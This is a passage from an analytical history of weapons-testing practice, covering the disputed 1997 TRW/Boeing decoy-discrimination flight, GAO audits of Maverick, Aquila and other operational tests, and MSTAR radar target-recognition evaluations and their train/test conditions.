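On August 13, 1997, the contractors reported in briefing charts that TRW's software had distinguished the mock warhead from the decoys. The charts omitted the problems that the contractors later disclosed. A longer report on August 22 called the test a success and the sensor's performance "excellent", but its body described the poor cooling, the noise, the lost data and the false alarms. When GAO asked how such a sensor could be excellent, Boeing replied that the sensor had produced useful data, that its officials knew of no other sensor that could do so at those temperatures, and that the flight had met all its objectives.

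More problems appeared in a briefing on December 11. The sensor had detected targets less often than expected, although the August 22 report had listed the detection requirement as satisfied. An attempt to correct the calibration by observing a star had given inconsistent results. Toward the end of the flight, the software had sharply raised the ranking of one decoy.

On April 1, 1998, the contractors disclosed in an addendum that TRW had obtained its successful result from about one-third of the target signals. They wrote it in response to questions from the project office that supervised Boeing, that office's technical contractor (Nichols Research), and criminal investigators. Project officials and Nichols engineers told the auditors that the contractors had explained all of these problems to them in person in late August 1997, but nobody could produce a record of those conversations.

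### The signals left out

Most of the unused signals came from early in the flight, when the sensor's temperature was fluctuating and the signals were intermittent. TRW had designed its software to avoid following false targets by dropping any object for which it received no new data within a certain time. TRW's engineers said that gaps in the early data would have made the software drop everything and start again. Boeing therefore concentrated on the period after the temperature had settled. TRW also said that the version of the software it had to use for the 60-day report could not process the full set of signals. According to TRW, a newer version had processed an expanded set shortly before the report was due and had again identified the warhead. The auditors did not find that analysis in the 60-day report.

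TRW's omission of the last seconds of the flight was more contentious. Schwartz alleged that TRW left them out because the software was then choosing a decoy. An engineering team that reviewed the software for the program office said TRW had stopped when objects began to leave the sensor's field of view, but GAO checked the data and found that TRW had stopped several seconds earlier. Boeing said the images had blurred as the sensor flew past the objects, which would not happen to a kill vehicle heading straight for them. GAO could not confirm that TRW had used all the unblurred signals.

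The April 1998 addendum covered a few more seconds of the flight than the August report. In those seconds the decoy's ranking rose, consistent with Schwartz's allegation, but the warhead still ranked first. Because the contractors did not present the whole flight, GAO could not determine whether the omitted part contained useful data, or whether the software would have ranked another object first if it had used that data.

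TRW also responded to the decoy's rise in importance by changing the model that generated the reference data. With the new reference data, the warhead gained importance and the software selected it. This was a reasonable way to prepare for the next flight, but TRW made the change after seeing these signals, so the signals could not serve as held-out data for testing the revised model.

### Schwartz's lawsuit and the outside reviews

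TRW hired Schwartz in September 1995. Part of her job was to help evaluate the Extended Kalman Filter Feature Extractor, a proposed addition to the software that TRW hoped would extract further features from the infrared signals. A Kalman filter is a mathematical method for estimating something that changes over time, such as an object's position, from noisy measurements. In February 1996 Schwartz reported that the addition could not extract the key features of various objects an enemy missile might release. She demanded that TRW tell Rockwell and the Pentagon, and TRW fired her in March.

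In April 1996 she sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over fraudulent claims and share in any money recovered. She later added a charge that TRW had misrepresented the results of the 1997 flight. TRW had removed the filter from its software in October 1996. Its officials said that the filter needed more speed and memory than the kill vehicle's computer had, and that the basic software would work adequately without it.

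Nichols Research tested the filter twice. In 1996 its engineers concluded that the filter was unlikely to help, because it needed a lot of advance information about a signal and was sensitive to noise. They had built their version from documents, without talking to TRW's engineers. After they were able to talk to those engineers in 1998, they changed the design and found that it could perform well against the simple threats then expected, though they doubted it would do so unless the targets and the way they deployed were well defined. The second test weakens Schwartz's broadest criticism of the filter but supports her concern about how much advance information it needed.

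Nichols also tested the basic software in 48 simulated attacks, and it met Boeing's requirement in 45 of them (94 percent). But Nichols cautioned that the attacks were simple and that its engineers had supplied perfect reference data. The engineers also left out any group of decoys as complex as the one flown in 1997, because the government had not required TRW to handle it. Nichols had planned to run the software on the real signals from the flight but did not, citing limited resources.

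The Pentagon's criminal investigator doubted that Nichols, a contractor to the project office, could be objective. In 1998 the program office therefore asked for another review from the Phase One Engineering Team, an advisory group that drew on federally funded research centers. Five scientists from three centers wrote their own versions of the software's critical functions, fed them signals from the flight and got essentially the same results as TRW. Their January 1999 report described the software as well designed and working properly but fragile, because its performance could degrade significantly if the reference data did not match what the sensor detected.

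The team agreed with TRW, but it could have caught an error only if the error was in TRW's ranking method, not in the signals or simulations the team had been given. The five scientists used the same third of the signals, already processed by Boeing and TRW, and built their reference data from 200 of TRW's 1,000 simulations. GAO therefore wrote that the team had neither proved nor disproved TRW's claim. A team member defended the approach by pointing out that Schwartz had not accused the contractors of tampering with the raw data or using inappropriate reference data.

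Officials of the National Academy of Sciences and the American Physical Society told the auditors that the reviewers were insiders unlikely to be very critical of the program, and that an unbiased panel should include critics. The program official who requested the review answered that he wanted people who already understood the subject and could finish quickly. The review took about eight months instead of the planned one or two.

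### The cut in decoys

The program office had planned to use the same nine objects in the first attempts to hit a warhead. In the three attempts between October 1999 and July 2000, it instead used a mock warhead and a single large balloon. Postol, who wrote to the White House in May 2000, alleged that the office had reduced the number of decoys to hide the sensor's weakness. He also accused the office and its contractors of tampering with the flight data, and argued that the objects in the 1997 flight showed no differences the sensor could have used to tell them apart.

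Program officials told GAO that they had followed the advice of an outside panel led by Larry Welch, the president of the Institute for Defense Analyses. After numerous failures in several missile defense programs, the panel concluded that the Pentagon first had to show that it could reliably hit a simple target. It advised leaving decoys out of the early attempts, but the program manager kept one decoy.

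The companies disagreed about how many objects to use in these flights. Raytheon, whose kill vehicle Boeing chose for them after taking charge of the whole system, wanted to keep all nine. It was confident that it could find the warhead among them, and keeping them would avoid changes to its software. Boeing and TRW had recommended four objects in December 1997, the month they briefed officials on the problems of the June flight. They argued that more decoys made it more likely that something would deploy unexpectedly. During the June flight, one medium balloon had inflated only partly, and another decoy had moved differently than expected.

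This record gives the program office a plausible reason unrelated to concealment. It also shows that Boeing and TRW knew their software might have trouble with objects that behaved unexpectedly, as an enemy's decoys might well do. Whatever the motive, interceptions with one balloon could not confirm that any kill vehicle would find a warhead among eight decoys. They also could not show that TRW's software worked, because the vehicle was Raytheon's. The Pentagon stopped funding Boeing's vehicle in mid-2000, which ended TRW's part in the work.

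### What GAO concluded about fraud

GAO found that Boeing and TRW had disclosed the main results and limitations of the flight to the project office in writing between August 1997 and April 1998, and that the office had enough information to understand them. GAO did not find that either company had committed fraud, but it criticized undefined words such as "success" and "excellent", which made misunderstanding more likely.

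GAO's auditors did not confirm that TRW's software had worked. They lacked the resources to run it on the raw signals themselves, and GAO wrote that it therefore "cannot attest to the accuracy" of TRW's claims. No one had independently verified the contractors' claim that the objects could be told apart. Mike Munn, a former chief scientist for missile defense at Lockheed, told the auditors that warheads and decoys probably do differ in the infrared, but that methods to predict the differences might not exist yet.

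The Justice Department decided in March 1999 not to join Schwartz's lawsuit. It relied mainly on the Nichols and Phase One reviews, neither of which had settled whether TRW's claim was true. It also considered a letter from the Army command that held the contract, which did not regard the bills for TRW's work as false claims and noted that a research contract of this kind required only the contractor's "best efforts". A company can meet that standard even if its software does not work, so the department's decision did not establish that TRW's reports were accurate. Schwartz continued her suit without the department's help.

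The Pentagon and the Justice Department agreed with the auditors' findings. The project office maintained that the problems were normal for an early developmental test, easy to correct, and no reason to doubt the reported success of the flight. The public evidence fits an overstated but real result better than a proven deception. The software apparently ranked the warhead first on the signals TRW chose, with a person tracking the objects and reference data prepared for those same objects. The contractors announced the success in August 1997 but did not state in writing until April 1998 how little of the data they had used to support it.

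### Licata's judgment and the case for demonstrations

These disputes were still open in 2000, when Licata reported a "growing view" that recently tested recognizers "don't validate the claims of their developers" in realistic settings. He was writing about image-based recognizers, so he probably did not have TRW's software in mind. He thought the industry spent too much effort on new algorithms and too little on fitting them to a sensor, a mission and a user. Only part of the community considered even the problem of finding a large building or bridge solved, and that view was recent, although this was one of the easier tasks for an air-launched weapon.

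Licata had worked among the people he criticized, so his opinion deserves attention. But he named no systems and gave no success rates, because he had decided to avoid details that might be proprietary or secret. That is understandable, but it leaves readers unable to check his claims. He was also a systems engineer, so his recommendation of more systems engineering favored his own profession. His statement is good evidence that doubts had spread within the industry, but not of how large the gap between claims and results was.

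Defenders of early demonstrations reply that critics hold them to the wrong standard. An engineer flying a new sensor in space for the first time wants to know whether it works at all. If the test also includes unfamiliar decoys, a failure may be hard to explain. The Welch panel used the same reasoning when it advised the Pentagon to hit a simple target first. The 1997 flight revealed faults, and by December the contractors had made or begun most of the necessary changes, almost two years before the first attempt to hit a warhead. DARPA likewise tested Assault Breaker's components separately before combining them. Van Atta and colleagues think the program's most important contribution may have been to try out the idea of attacking tanks far behind the front and to keep its developers funded.

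This is a good argument for running easy tests and against treating favorable conditions as a sign of bad faith. It is weaker when officials use the results to decide something the test was not designed to settle. In 1981, GAO objected to a schedule on which the Pentagon would have decided about full-scale development with little evidence beyond DARPA's simple early trials, though it did not object to starting with such trials. After the 1997 flight, the Phase One team predicted that TRW's software would also find the warhead in the next test, provided that the objects deployed as expected. It said this partly because Boeing's sensor had already observed the objects planned for that test, which would help TRW prepare the reference data. That was a sensible prediction for a test with familiar decoys, but an enemy would not let the sensor observe its decoys in advance.

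## What auditors found in military operational tests

GAO reviewed some of the military's operational tests in the 1980s and often found the same favorable conditions as in contractors' demonstrations, including familiar terrain, good weather and conspicuous targets. Human crews recognized the targets in most of these tests, so the reviews are better evidence about how the military tested its weapons than about any recognition algorithm.

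### The infrared Maverick

The Maverick is a missile that aircraft fire at tanks and other small ground targets. The infrared version has a heat-sensing seeker that sends a picture to a display in the cockpit. The pilot looks for a vehicle on the display, locks the missile onto it and fires. The missile then tracks the target by itself. Losing the target is a machine error, while locking onto a truck instead of a tank is a human error.

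In 1977 a joint test force led by the Air Force tried the missile at Fort Polk, Louisiana, with pilots who simulated the launches. The force reported "impressive capabilities" in a "highly realistic environment". GAO's *How Well Do The Military Services Perform Jointly In Combat?* (1984) disputed the claim of realism. Four better-than-average pilots had flown all the missions, mostly in excellent weather, over one small target area that offered the same cues on every pass. No friendly troops were on the ground, so the pilots never had to tell friend from enemy. The test force had no formal rule for deciding which data to discard. It also did not fully report some difficulties, such as pilots' trouble hitting targets about as warm as their background.

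The Air Force ran its own operational test at five sites from February 1981 to August 1982. In a letter to Senator David Pryor, GAO (1983) reported that the pilots had trained in the same area where they flew their test missions, and some missions included up to fifteen passes. A pilot who has found a group of tanks once knows where to look the next time, so the effective sample size was probably much smaller than the number of passes. The test used other vehicles in place of Soviet ones, which the Air Force's testers listed as a limitation. The missile was also unfinished, and the testers often sent it back to the contractor for repairs. Pentagon officials said this made its operational performance very hard to assess.

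Pilots sometimes scored poorly even under favorable conditions. In one set of missions, a single pilot attacked a simulated fuel depot after being briefed on its exact location. The valid targets were a large fuel bladder and a group of 55-gallon drums, and two empty earth enclosures served as false targets. GAO sorted the missions into three bands by how often pilots launched at valid targets, and these missions fell into the lowest.

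By GAO's count, reduced visibility was a factor in 3 of 23 test missions at Fort Polk and 1 of 14 in a 1978 test in Europe. In the 1981–82 test, it was a factor in only one mission, which was devoted to countermeasures. The crew made nine passes on that mission, and light fog and a faulty navigation system added to their difficulties. The Air Force had planned to measure the effect of bad weather during development by watching targets from a tower, but it abandoned this after three months of poor data. The loss of the tower data was more serious because peacetime safety rules limited what pilots could try in the air.

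The Air Force's testers said they had not determined the effects of rain, snow and fog. Only three missions, with a total of seven passes, took place in light drizzle. The test included 32 missions in air at least as humid as a German summer, and pilots found fewer targets as humidity rose. That trend supports the critics' claim that dry air helps an infrared seeker, but the missions also differed in site and time of day, so humidity may not explain all of it.

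Meanwhile the Air Force was reducing its claims for the missile. A 1976 planning document had promised a "complete day/night/adverse weather system", though one unable to see through heavy fog or cloud. In January 1983 the Tactical Air Command, which would use the missile, described it as suitable for "reduced visibility". Its officials explained that they meant low visual contrast, as in haze or when flying into the setting sun, and that nobody had intended the missile for rain or snow. GAO had counted missions by how far the pilots could see, so its count is a fair test of the 1976 promise but not of the narrower 1983 claim.

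### A second test on unfamiliar ground

Officials in the Office of the Secretary of Defense wanted to know whether pilots could find valid targets in places they had not seen before. The Air Force's plan for a follow-on test therefore put training and testing on separate ranges or, if that was impossible, at separate sites, much as AI developers keep test data apart from training data. Each F-16 pilot would fly two missions and each F-111 pilot five. A mission would include only two valid passes, with the approaches at least 90 degrees apart. The pilot would see the target and its landmarks from a different side on the second pass, which would limit how much the first pass could help.

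The Air Force carried out at least the first part of the plan. According to GAO's *Weapons Testing* (1988), the follow-on test ran from May 1984 to December 1985, partly at Volk Field, which the Air Force chose because the selected pilots did not know it. National Guard tank units trained in Soviet tactics played the enemy. GAO's account does not confirm the limit of two valid passes or the 90-degree separation. But it reports that on half the flights, testers added clutter by setting out burning oil drums after the aircraft's second pass, so some flights probably had more than two passes, though perhaps not more than two valid ones.

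The pilots still had a lot of help. Before the flight, intelligence officers told them the moving tank column's location to within a few kilometers. The target area was flat, clear and easy to tell from the surrounding land, and the attack runs began at a prominent rock outcrop. Of the 17 vehicles, 14 were armored, so a pilot choosing at random had an 82 percent chance of picking an armored one. Air Force intelligence officials thought a column with more trucks than tanks was equally likely in war. The pilots were among the Air Force's most proficient, and they did not have to dodge air defenses while searching.

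The public versions of the 1983 and 1988 reports omit the success rates from both tests because they are classified. Readers therefore can't tell whether scores fell when the pilots flew over unfamiliar ground, so they can't test the critics' claim about known ranges.

Officials also disagreed about what to count as success. The Air Force reported the probability of a hit. Other Pentagon offices and GAO wanted the probability of a successful mission, which they calculated by multiplying seven steps:

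P(mission success) = P(find the area) × P(find the group of targets) × P(hold the lock) × P(it is a vehicle) × P(it is armored) × P(launch and hit) × P(kill)

If, for illustration, each of seven steps had a 90 percent chance of success once the earlier steps had succeeded, the mission would succeed 48 percent of the time. A commander could therefore expect too much from a high hit rate even if the rate was accurate.

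### Six systems and one checklist

The follow-on Maverick test was one of six that GAO reviewed in 1988 at the request of four members of Congress. They wanted to know how well the services were testing under the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office Congress had created in 1983. The auditors looked for major non-nuclear weapons that had reached the decision on full production after the first permanent director took office in April 1985. Ten qualified. From these, the auditors chose six that were recent and had missions in common, with two from each service:

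- **Army:** a scout helicopter with a sight mounted above its rotor, and the Aquila drone.
- **Navy:** the conventional Tomahawk cruise missile, and the Aegis air defense system for a new destroyer.
- **Air Force:** the infrared Maverick, and the LANTIRN night-attack pods, which went into production without their planned recognizer.

The auditors assessed every test with the same list of questions, which they drew largely from the Pentagon's own rules for testing. They marked a significant problem wherever a weakness could affect conclusions about the weapon, and checked their coding for consistency across the six cases. The questions about realism gave these results:

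| Was this realistic? | Systems with a significant problem |
|---|---|
| Operating units | 2 of 6 |
| Operators | 4 of 6 |
| Support units | 4 of 5 |
| Support personnel | 4 of 5 |
| Stress on equipment | 6 of 6 |
| Stress on personnel | 5 of 6 |
| Combat tactics | 6 of 6 |
| Physical environment | 5 of 6 |
| Targets | 4 of 6 |
| Enemy threats | 5 of 5 |
| Condition of the tested system | 2 of 6 |

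The totals of five exclude systems to which a question did not apply or for which the auditors lacked information. GAO concluded that performance estimates from these tests "tend to be biased upward" and that performance under more realistic stress was unknown. It warned against ranking programs by their number of marks, because a program with poor records or uninformative officials might show fewer problems than one that documented its tests well.

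### Routes, scenes and targets the testers knew

Crews' familiarity with the test conditions was a recurring problem. In the first test of the scout helicopter, the crews knew where the enemy was and knew the California range so well that they hardly had to navigate. The Army trained the crews for the second test somewhere else, but then gave them six weeks of training and practice on the range before the scored trials. They also knew that each of five zones would contain one group of targets, so they could stop searching a zone once they had found its group. LANTIRN pilots flew their routes by day before flying them at night for the test.

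The Tomahawk flights come closest to a test of machine recognition. Near its target, the missile compares the ground below with stored pictures to correct its course. The Navy used six stored scenes, often repeatedly, and earlier flights had shown that some of them worked. GAO found that the missiles flew only with maps and scenes known to be effective, and that this "very probably biased test results upwards". Safety was one reason for the choice, since a cruise missile that strays off course over the United States is dangerous. But the flights could not show how often the missile would fail to match an untried scene.

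Some targets were also unusually easy to see in the infrared. For live launches and some other trials, the Air Force used obsolete M-47 tanks with gasoline engines. By one estimate, they were 200 degrees Celsius hotter than the M-60 tanks then in service, which had diesel engines like Soviet tanks. GAO accepted that firing missiles at old tanks was a reasonable way to save money. But in a LANTIRN test of countermeasures, the testers placed M-47s with a column of M-60s because the pilots could not find the M-60s. This is good evidence that the choice of tank mattered, although the report gives no detection rates for the two types.

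Stationary targets can make a test easier or harder. The tanks in the LANTIRN test did not move, which GAO said helped the system because a moving tank is harder to lock onto. The targets in the second scout helicopter test did not move either, but Army officials argued that this made the test more challenging because movement generally makes a vehicle easier to notice. Both arguments are reasonable, since the first is about locking on and the second is about detection. A scout would encounter both moving and parked vehicles in war, but both tests used only stationary ones.

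The second helicopter test also shows how easily people can confuse a sensor's performance with its crew's. Early on, the crews complained that they had trouble making out targets with the infrared sensor. About three weeks into the scored trials, a manufacturer's representative came to teach them how to tune it. One crew had never found more than two of the five target groups before the class, but found all five on the first trial after it. The equipment was the same, so the earlier misses probably came from poor training.

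One trial can't show how much the class helped in general. The Army's statistical analysis found only a small effect, though GAO thought the method could have detected only a very large one. The comparison with the Apache attack helicopter was also unfair, because Apache crews had a technically similar infrared sensor and made the same complaint about their training, but the Army did not give them the class.

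### Aquila

Aquila was a small drone that Army crews launched from a truck to look for targets beyond the front line and direct artillery onto them. Operators in a ground control station watched black-and-white video and decided what they were seeing. The Army tested the system at Fort Hood, Texas, from November 1986 to March 1987.

Two contractor technicians who were there to collect data repeatedly intervened in the test, despite warnings from Army officials. In one case a technician entered the control station without permission and advised the crew, who were having trouble with aborted launches. In another, a technician gave unrequested advice during a mission. Contractor representatives were supposed only to answer questions at the meetings where officials scored equipment failures, but they argued, in one case for about three hours, and several failures ended up in a less serious category.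 The Pentagon's inspector general concluded that the contractor's involvement had broken the law.

These interventions could have raised Aquila's scores for launching and reliability, but there is no evidence that the technicians pointed out targets. Other conditions probably did help the crews find targets. Soldiers simulating enemy air defenses left for another exercise after two weeks. The operators knew nobody was tracking the drone anymore and changed how they flew it to detect more targets. Fort Hood also has far fewer trees than the parts of Europe where the Army expected to use Aquila. The Army's test agency considered this unimportant, but GAO pointed out that the drone could not keep tracking a vehicle that moved behind trees.

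The Army calculated three detection rates for groups of moving targets. Each used the same number of detections but divided it by a different number of targets:

| Moving target groups counted | Detected |
|---|---|
| All groups in the areas the commander assigned | 23% |
| Groups in the areas the drone searched | 31% |
| Groups that came into the camera's view | 42% |

The last figure best measures how well operators recognized what was in front of them, but a commander who wants to know how much of the enemy Aquila will find needs the first. The Army's test agency based its overall conclusion on the 42 percent figure, which it adjusted further for viewing geometry. It concluded that Aquila could adequately detect, recognize and locate targets that appeared in view when the drone searched at the correct geometry. GAO called the use of this figure to describe performance on a mission "highly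 questionable."

The Army's standards for Aquila allowed frequent failure. Aquila had to launch successfully 80 percent of the time, find 30 percent of stationary target groups, and guide half of its laser-guided shells onto a stationary target. A system that exactly met all three standards would hit a target in about 12 percent of attempts, although one flight could include several attempts. Testers could also count a trial as a success for Aquila if the mission failed because of another part of the artillery system. Eleanor Chelimsky (1988), in *Weapons Testing*, GAO's testimony to a House panel, described this general problem as tests in which the system succeeded even though its mission failed.

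The tests revealed Aquila's faults even though the conditions were favorable. Fewer than half of the attempted launches succeeded, and the Army proposed canceling the program before the decision on full production.

### Optimism inside the Pentagon

In all six cases, the military test agencies stated conclusions that went beyond their evidence. In four, they reported that a system had met a requirement when it had not. In its report on the second scout helicopter test, the Army claimed "vast superiority" over the alternatives, but the helicopter had outperformed them in only two of the five areas tested. After the first test, evaluators calculated an average daytime detection range from 120 detections, and this average fell short of the requirement. The final evaluation used only the 88 detections from attack missions, whose average met the requirement. The report gave no reason for leaving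 out the other 32.

Congress had created the Director's office partly to correct such reports, but the office also tended to overrate weapons. It told Congress that LANTIRN pilots had flown over unfamiliar, "first look" routes, although the same pilots had already flown them by day. It also said that the Air Force could not have tested the Maverick against mobile air defenses because no simulators existed. Simulators did exist, and officials in the office later told the auditors that using them would have cost too much and delayed the test. GAO found several statements that overrated a weapon's performance and none that underrated it.

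The office did sometimes challenge the services. It judged the scout helicopter effective in only one of its three planned roles, and the Pentagon then approved 179 helicopters instead of the 578 the Army wanted. Three other Pentagon offices had similar doubts, so the office may not have been solely responsible for the cut. It also told the Air Force that test results did not justify full production of the LANTIRN targeting pod. But it agreed to delay its report to Congress unless the Air Force exceeded 81 pods a year, the number it already planned to buy in the first year.

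The optimistic reports came from military agencies, which are usually thought to check industry's exaggerations, and the office that supervised those agencies sometimes repeated the reports' claims. Contractors also influenced some of the tests, most clearly Aquila's. Omitting a limitation does not prove dishonesty, since a test agency may sincerely think it unimportant, as the Army's did with the missing trees. But the decision makers who read these reports could not judge the importance of limitations that were left out.

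### How far the 1988 findings reach

GAO did not claim that its six cases represented all weapons programs. It excluded nuclear weapons. It also excluded programs still in earlier stages, so it could have missed the effect of recent improvements in test planning. GAO had no comparable set of tests from before 1983, so it couldn't say whether the new office had made testing better or worse.

The members of Congress who requested the review asked GAO not to seek formal comments from the Pentagon. The auditors received informal comments from the Director's office and made some changes, but the published report contains no full reply from the services. Classified deletions also make the auditors' judgments harder to check. In the Aegis case, the report shows that the crews could work out the direction of an attack in advance, but most of the results are deleted.

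Some of the limitations were unavoidable. Aviation rules required two chase planes to keep each Tomahawk in sight, so the Navy could not test the missile at night or in bad weather. LANTIRN was meant for a pilot flying alone, but the Air Force put a second pilot in the back seat for safety. The auditors accepted such reasons and objected mainly when a report omitted the limitation.

A more basic problem is that the checklist identifies possible sources of error but doesn't measure their effects. Some conditions may have lowered the scores. At Fort Hood, vehicles unrelated to the test kept crossing the range, and Aquila's crews wasted time reporting them. The auditors' conclusion that the bias was mostly upward is plausible because so many of the problems made the task easier. But the public record supports only a rough guess at how many percentage points the favorable conditions added.

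### The test office since 1988

By the 2010s the services were complaining that the Director's office demanded too much testing. GAO examined these disputes in *DOD Operational Testing* (2015). The office had overseen 454 programs in fiscal years 2010 to 2014, and service officials said 42 of them had significant disagreements with it. GAO studied ten of the most serious cases and found that the office had raised valid concerns in every one. Some involved the same issues as in 1988, such as whether a test included current threats or took place in the right environment.

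In two of the ten programs, officials objected that the office's reports obscured that their systems had met the requirements. In 1988 the auditors had faulted the office for making weapons look too good. But the auditors examined different questions in the two reviews, so the reviews don't prove that the office's reports had become more accurate. The ten cases also covered ships, aircraft, radars and a combat helmet, so they reveal little about target recognition in particular.

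The services' complaint about cost had some basis, but very expensive tests were rare. In one case, the office wanted an unmanned ship, at an estimated cost of $320 million to $470 million, to test a destroyer's defenses against incoming missiles at close range. It argued that the Navy could not safely run such tests on a crewed ship, and that earlier tests with an unmanned ship had uncovered faults that safer methods would have missed. In 2011 the office looked at 78 programs and estimated that operational testing added an average of about 1 percent to acquisition costs. GAO noted that an independent assessment that year found no significant evidence that testers typically imposed unplanned requirements, costs or delays.

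In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, arguing that some of its work was redundant and not required by law. That is close to its 1988 size of just over 40 staff. GAO found in a 2026 review that the cuts had weakened the office's oversight. The office has also said it plans to draw on contractors' test data. Both the cuts and this plan were under debate in 2026.

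Contractor data could help make up for small samples in operational tests. The Navy's operational testers flew only four Tomahawks in 1985 and four more in 1987, too few for reliable statistics, and a contractor may have many more trials. But adding them to the operational results is safe only if the conditions are comparable. When the Air Force averaged its trials of laser-guided bombs with LANTIRN, it combined simulated releases with real ones, although the simulated releases had scored 23 percentage points higher. It also combined two test areas whose hit rates on actual targets differed by 60 percentage points.

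Evaluators who use a contractor's data would therefore need the success rate, the conditions of each trial, and the trials that the company left out. They would also need enough staff to check the company's scoring. GAO found that 17 of the 31 people at one early meeting to score the scout helicopter's reliability worked for contractors.

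## Independent evaluations that changed the test conditions

Government laboratories could separate effects that operational tests mixed together. They ran recognition software on selected images and deliberately varied the conditions. The Army began evaluating recognizers in the early 1980s. In the 1990s, the Air Force and DARPA made changed conditions central to MSTAR, their radar recognition program.

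### MSTAR's extended conditions

*Moving and stationary target acquisition and recognition (MSTAR) model-based automatic target recognition* (Diemunsch and Wissinger, 1998) describes software that identifies vehicles in radar images. The software selects a possible vehicle type and pose, uses a stored model of that vehicle to predict its radar image, and compares the prediction with the real image. It then searches for the type and pose that fit best.

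Simpler recognizers compare the image with stored examples. Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996) argued in *MSTAR extended operating conditions* that this limits them to the situations in the reference data, whereas software can adjust a model to a new viewing angle or turret position without retraining. Tests close to the training conditions could not verify this advantage, because stored examples might work just as well there.

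El-Darymli, Gill and colleagues (2016) explain in *Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* that the training data determine whether a condition counts as standard or extended. The same image can therefore be standard for one recognizer and extended for another. For example, a tank with its turret turned is an extended condition only if all the training images show turrets facing forward. A claim of success under extended conditions means little unless the developer also describes the training data.

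MSTAR's extended conditions included views of vehicles from every side, as well as the changes in the table below. The last column lists what the program's publicly released images contain, according to *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)* (Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross, 2004).

| Extended condition | Example | Public target images |
|---|---|---|
| Depression angle | Radar looks down more steeply | Mainly 15, 17, 30 and 45 degrees |
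| Squint angle | Radar looks ahead or behind, not straight to the side | Not listed as a variable |
| Movable parts | Turned turret, open hatch | Three vehicles, at 30 and 45 degrees only |
| Configuration | Added fuel barrels or reactive armor | One T-62 and five T-72 tanks |
| Variants of one type | Different versions of the T-72 | Several |
| Concealment | Another object hides part of the vehicle | Not listed as a variable |

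The program collected these images near Huntsville, Alabama, in September 1995 and at Eglin Air Force Base, Florida, in November 1996, using a Sandia National Laboratories radar with one-foot resolution. The public set has 17,096 target images, but they show only 23 objects, 11 of them T-72 tanks. In 743 of the images, about 4 percent, the vehicles have their parts moved.

It is hard to change just one condition with these images. Images of vehicles with moved parts come from a separately numbered scene, so comparing them with ordinary images of the same vehicle may also change the background. Some T-72s appear only in the Alabama collection and others only in the Florida one, so a test on an unfamiliar tank may also change the site. Wise and colleagues assumed the difference between collections was unimportant and ignored it when dividing the data. That assumption is risky because a recognizer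 can pick up cues from the background in these images.

### How a changed condition affects the image

A vehicle blocks the radar beam and casts a shadow, whose shape helps to identify it. On level ground, simple geometry gives the length of the shadow:

shadow length = height ÷ tan(depression angle)

An object 2.2 meters high casts a shadow 7.2 meters long at a depression angle of 17 degrees, 8.2 meters long at 15 degrees and 2.2 meters long at 45 degrees. A recognizer trained at 17 degrees and tested at 15 therefore gets nearly the same shadow shape, while at 45 degrees the shadow is less than a third as long as it was in training.

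Reflections from neighboring surfaces interfere with one another and cover a radar image with a grainy pattern called speckle. Dudgeon noted that changing the viewing angle by a few degrees alters this pattern significantly but leaves the vehicle's outline almost the same. A recognizer that treats the speckle in its stored examples as part of the target may then fail to match the new image to them.

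A mean-squared-error classifier, a simple recognizer that researchers often use as a baseline, shows how such changes cause mistakes. It compares the image with each stored template, pixel by pixel, and chooses the template with the smallest error:

mean squared error = sum of (image pixel − template pixel)² ÷ number of pixels

If turning the turret moves one bright reflection to a neighboring dark pixel, the classifier counts two errors, one where the reflection was and one where it is now. It would count only one if the reflection had disappeared. A vehicle with a slightly turned turret can therefore match its own template worse than it would with the reflection missing.

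Worrell, Parker and Bryant (1997) used mean squared error to study how much radar images vary within one vehicle type. Earlier researchers had trained and tested on different variants of the same vehicle, and the images of some types varied so much that recognition became difficult. Mixture templates, which combine several examples, improved classification. This supports the critics' claim about known targets, at least for some vehicles, but also shows that developers could reduce the problem with more varied training data.

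Later work with neural networks supports the same conclusion. *On the Utility and Limitations of the MSTAR Dataset* reports preliminary experiments on a newer set of radar images in which merely shifting or rotating the target substantially reduced performance.

### Keeping developers out of the test

*MSTAR evaluation methodology* (Ross and Mossing, 1999) draws on three years of regular evaluations that Ross and Mossing called independent. They discussed the choice of test conditions, the performance measures and the scoring tools. A developer who controls any of these can raise a score without improving the recognizer. They also wanted to assess "extensibility" and "scalability", roughly whether a recognizer can cope with new conditions and with a longer list of targets.

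The MSTAR program itself provided the resources for these evaluations. The evaluators could be independent of the companies writing the algorithms, but the program still had an interest in good results. That interest matters less when evaluators compare two conditions on fixed data than when they decide whether a recognizer is good enough.

In 2003, Wise and colleagues released software that limits a developer's control over the test. It strips each image file of information that a user in the field would not have, then presents the images one at a time. The recognizer must decide whether each image contains a target before the software reveals the answer. The rules also forbid using the recorded site, time or coordinates in that decision.

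Training begins with only 72 images of a single T-72 and 72 images of the plainest backgrounds. The recognizer is then tested on ten sets of images, called missions. The easiest mission has T-72s in their normal state against similar backgrounds. The hardest has several types of combat vehicle, buildings and other man-made clutter, plus a truck and a bulldozer that the recognizer must not report as targets. The recognizer may learn from its mistakes between images, because the test was meant to encourage systems that adapt.

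This was a research tool and could not guarantee a blind test, because all its images were already public and a developer could have studied them beforehand. Only data that evaluators withhold can rule that out.

### The Army's model landscape

By 1997 the Army had evaluated more than 75 recognizer implementations, according to Ratches and colleagues. Its Night Vision and Electronic Sensors Directorate at Fort Belvoir, Virginia, had tested almost every processor the Defense Department had developed at least once.

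Much of this testing used a model landscape at a scale of 1 to 400. Staff hand-painted the miniature vehicles, rocks and trees to look as real ones do to a heat-sensing camera. A television camera filmed the model, and the evaluators reversed black and white to make the picture resemble an infrared image. The evaluators could show the same scene to recognizers built years apart, or change only one feature of it.

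The evaluators used the model to compare algorithms and measure progress, not to predict performance in combat. Several experiments gave good support for this use, finding statistically identical performance on real infrared images and on matching images of the model. Computer-generated scenes were less reliable. Ratches (2011) wrote in *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks* that they gave realistic detection rates but very different false alarm rates.

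One set of tests varied the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the difference in brightness between a target and its surroundings divided by the sensor noise. For all eight recognizers, the detection rate rose with this ratio and began to level off somewhere between 4 and 7. Some recognizers kept detecting fainter targets, but only because their developers had set thresholds that also let through many false alarms.

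These curves help explain why it mattered that testers heated the targets for Assault Breaker's submunitions and used old tanks with hot engines for the Maverick. Extra heat can lift a target above the bend, where a recognizer detects it much more often, though more heat makes little difference once the target is well above it. Calculating how much the heat raised the scores in those tests would require their signal-to-noise ratios.

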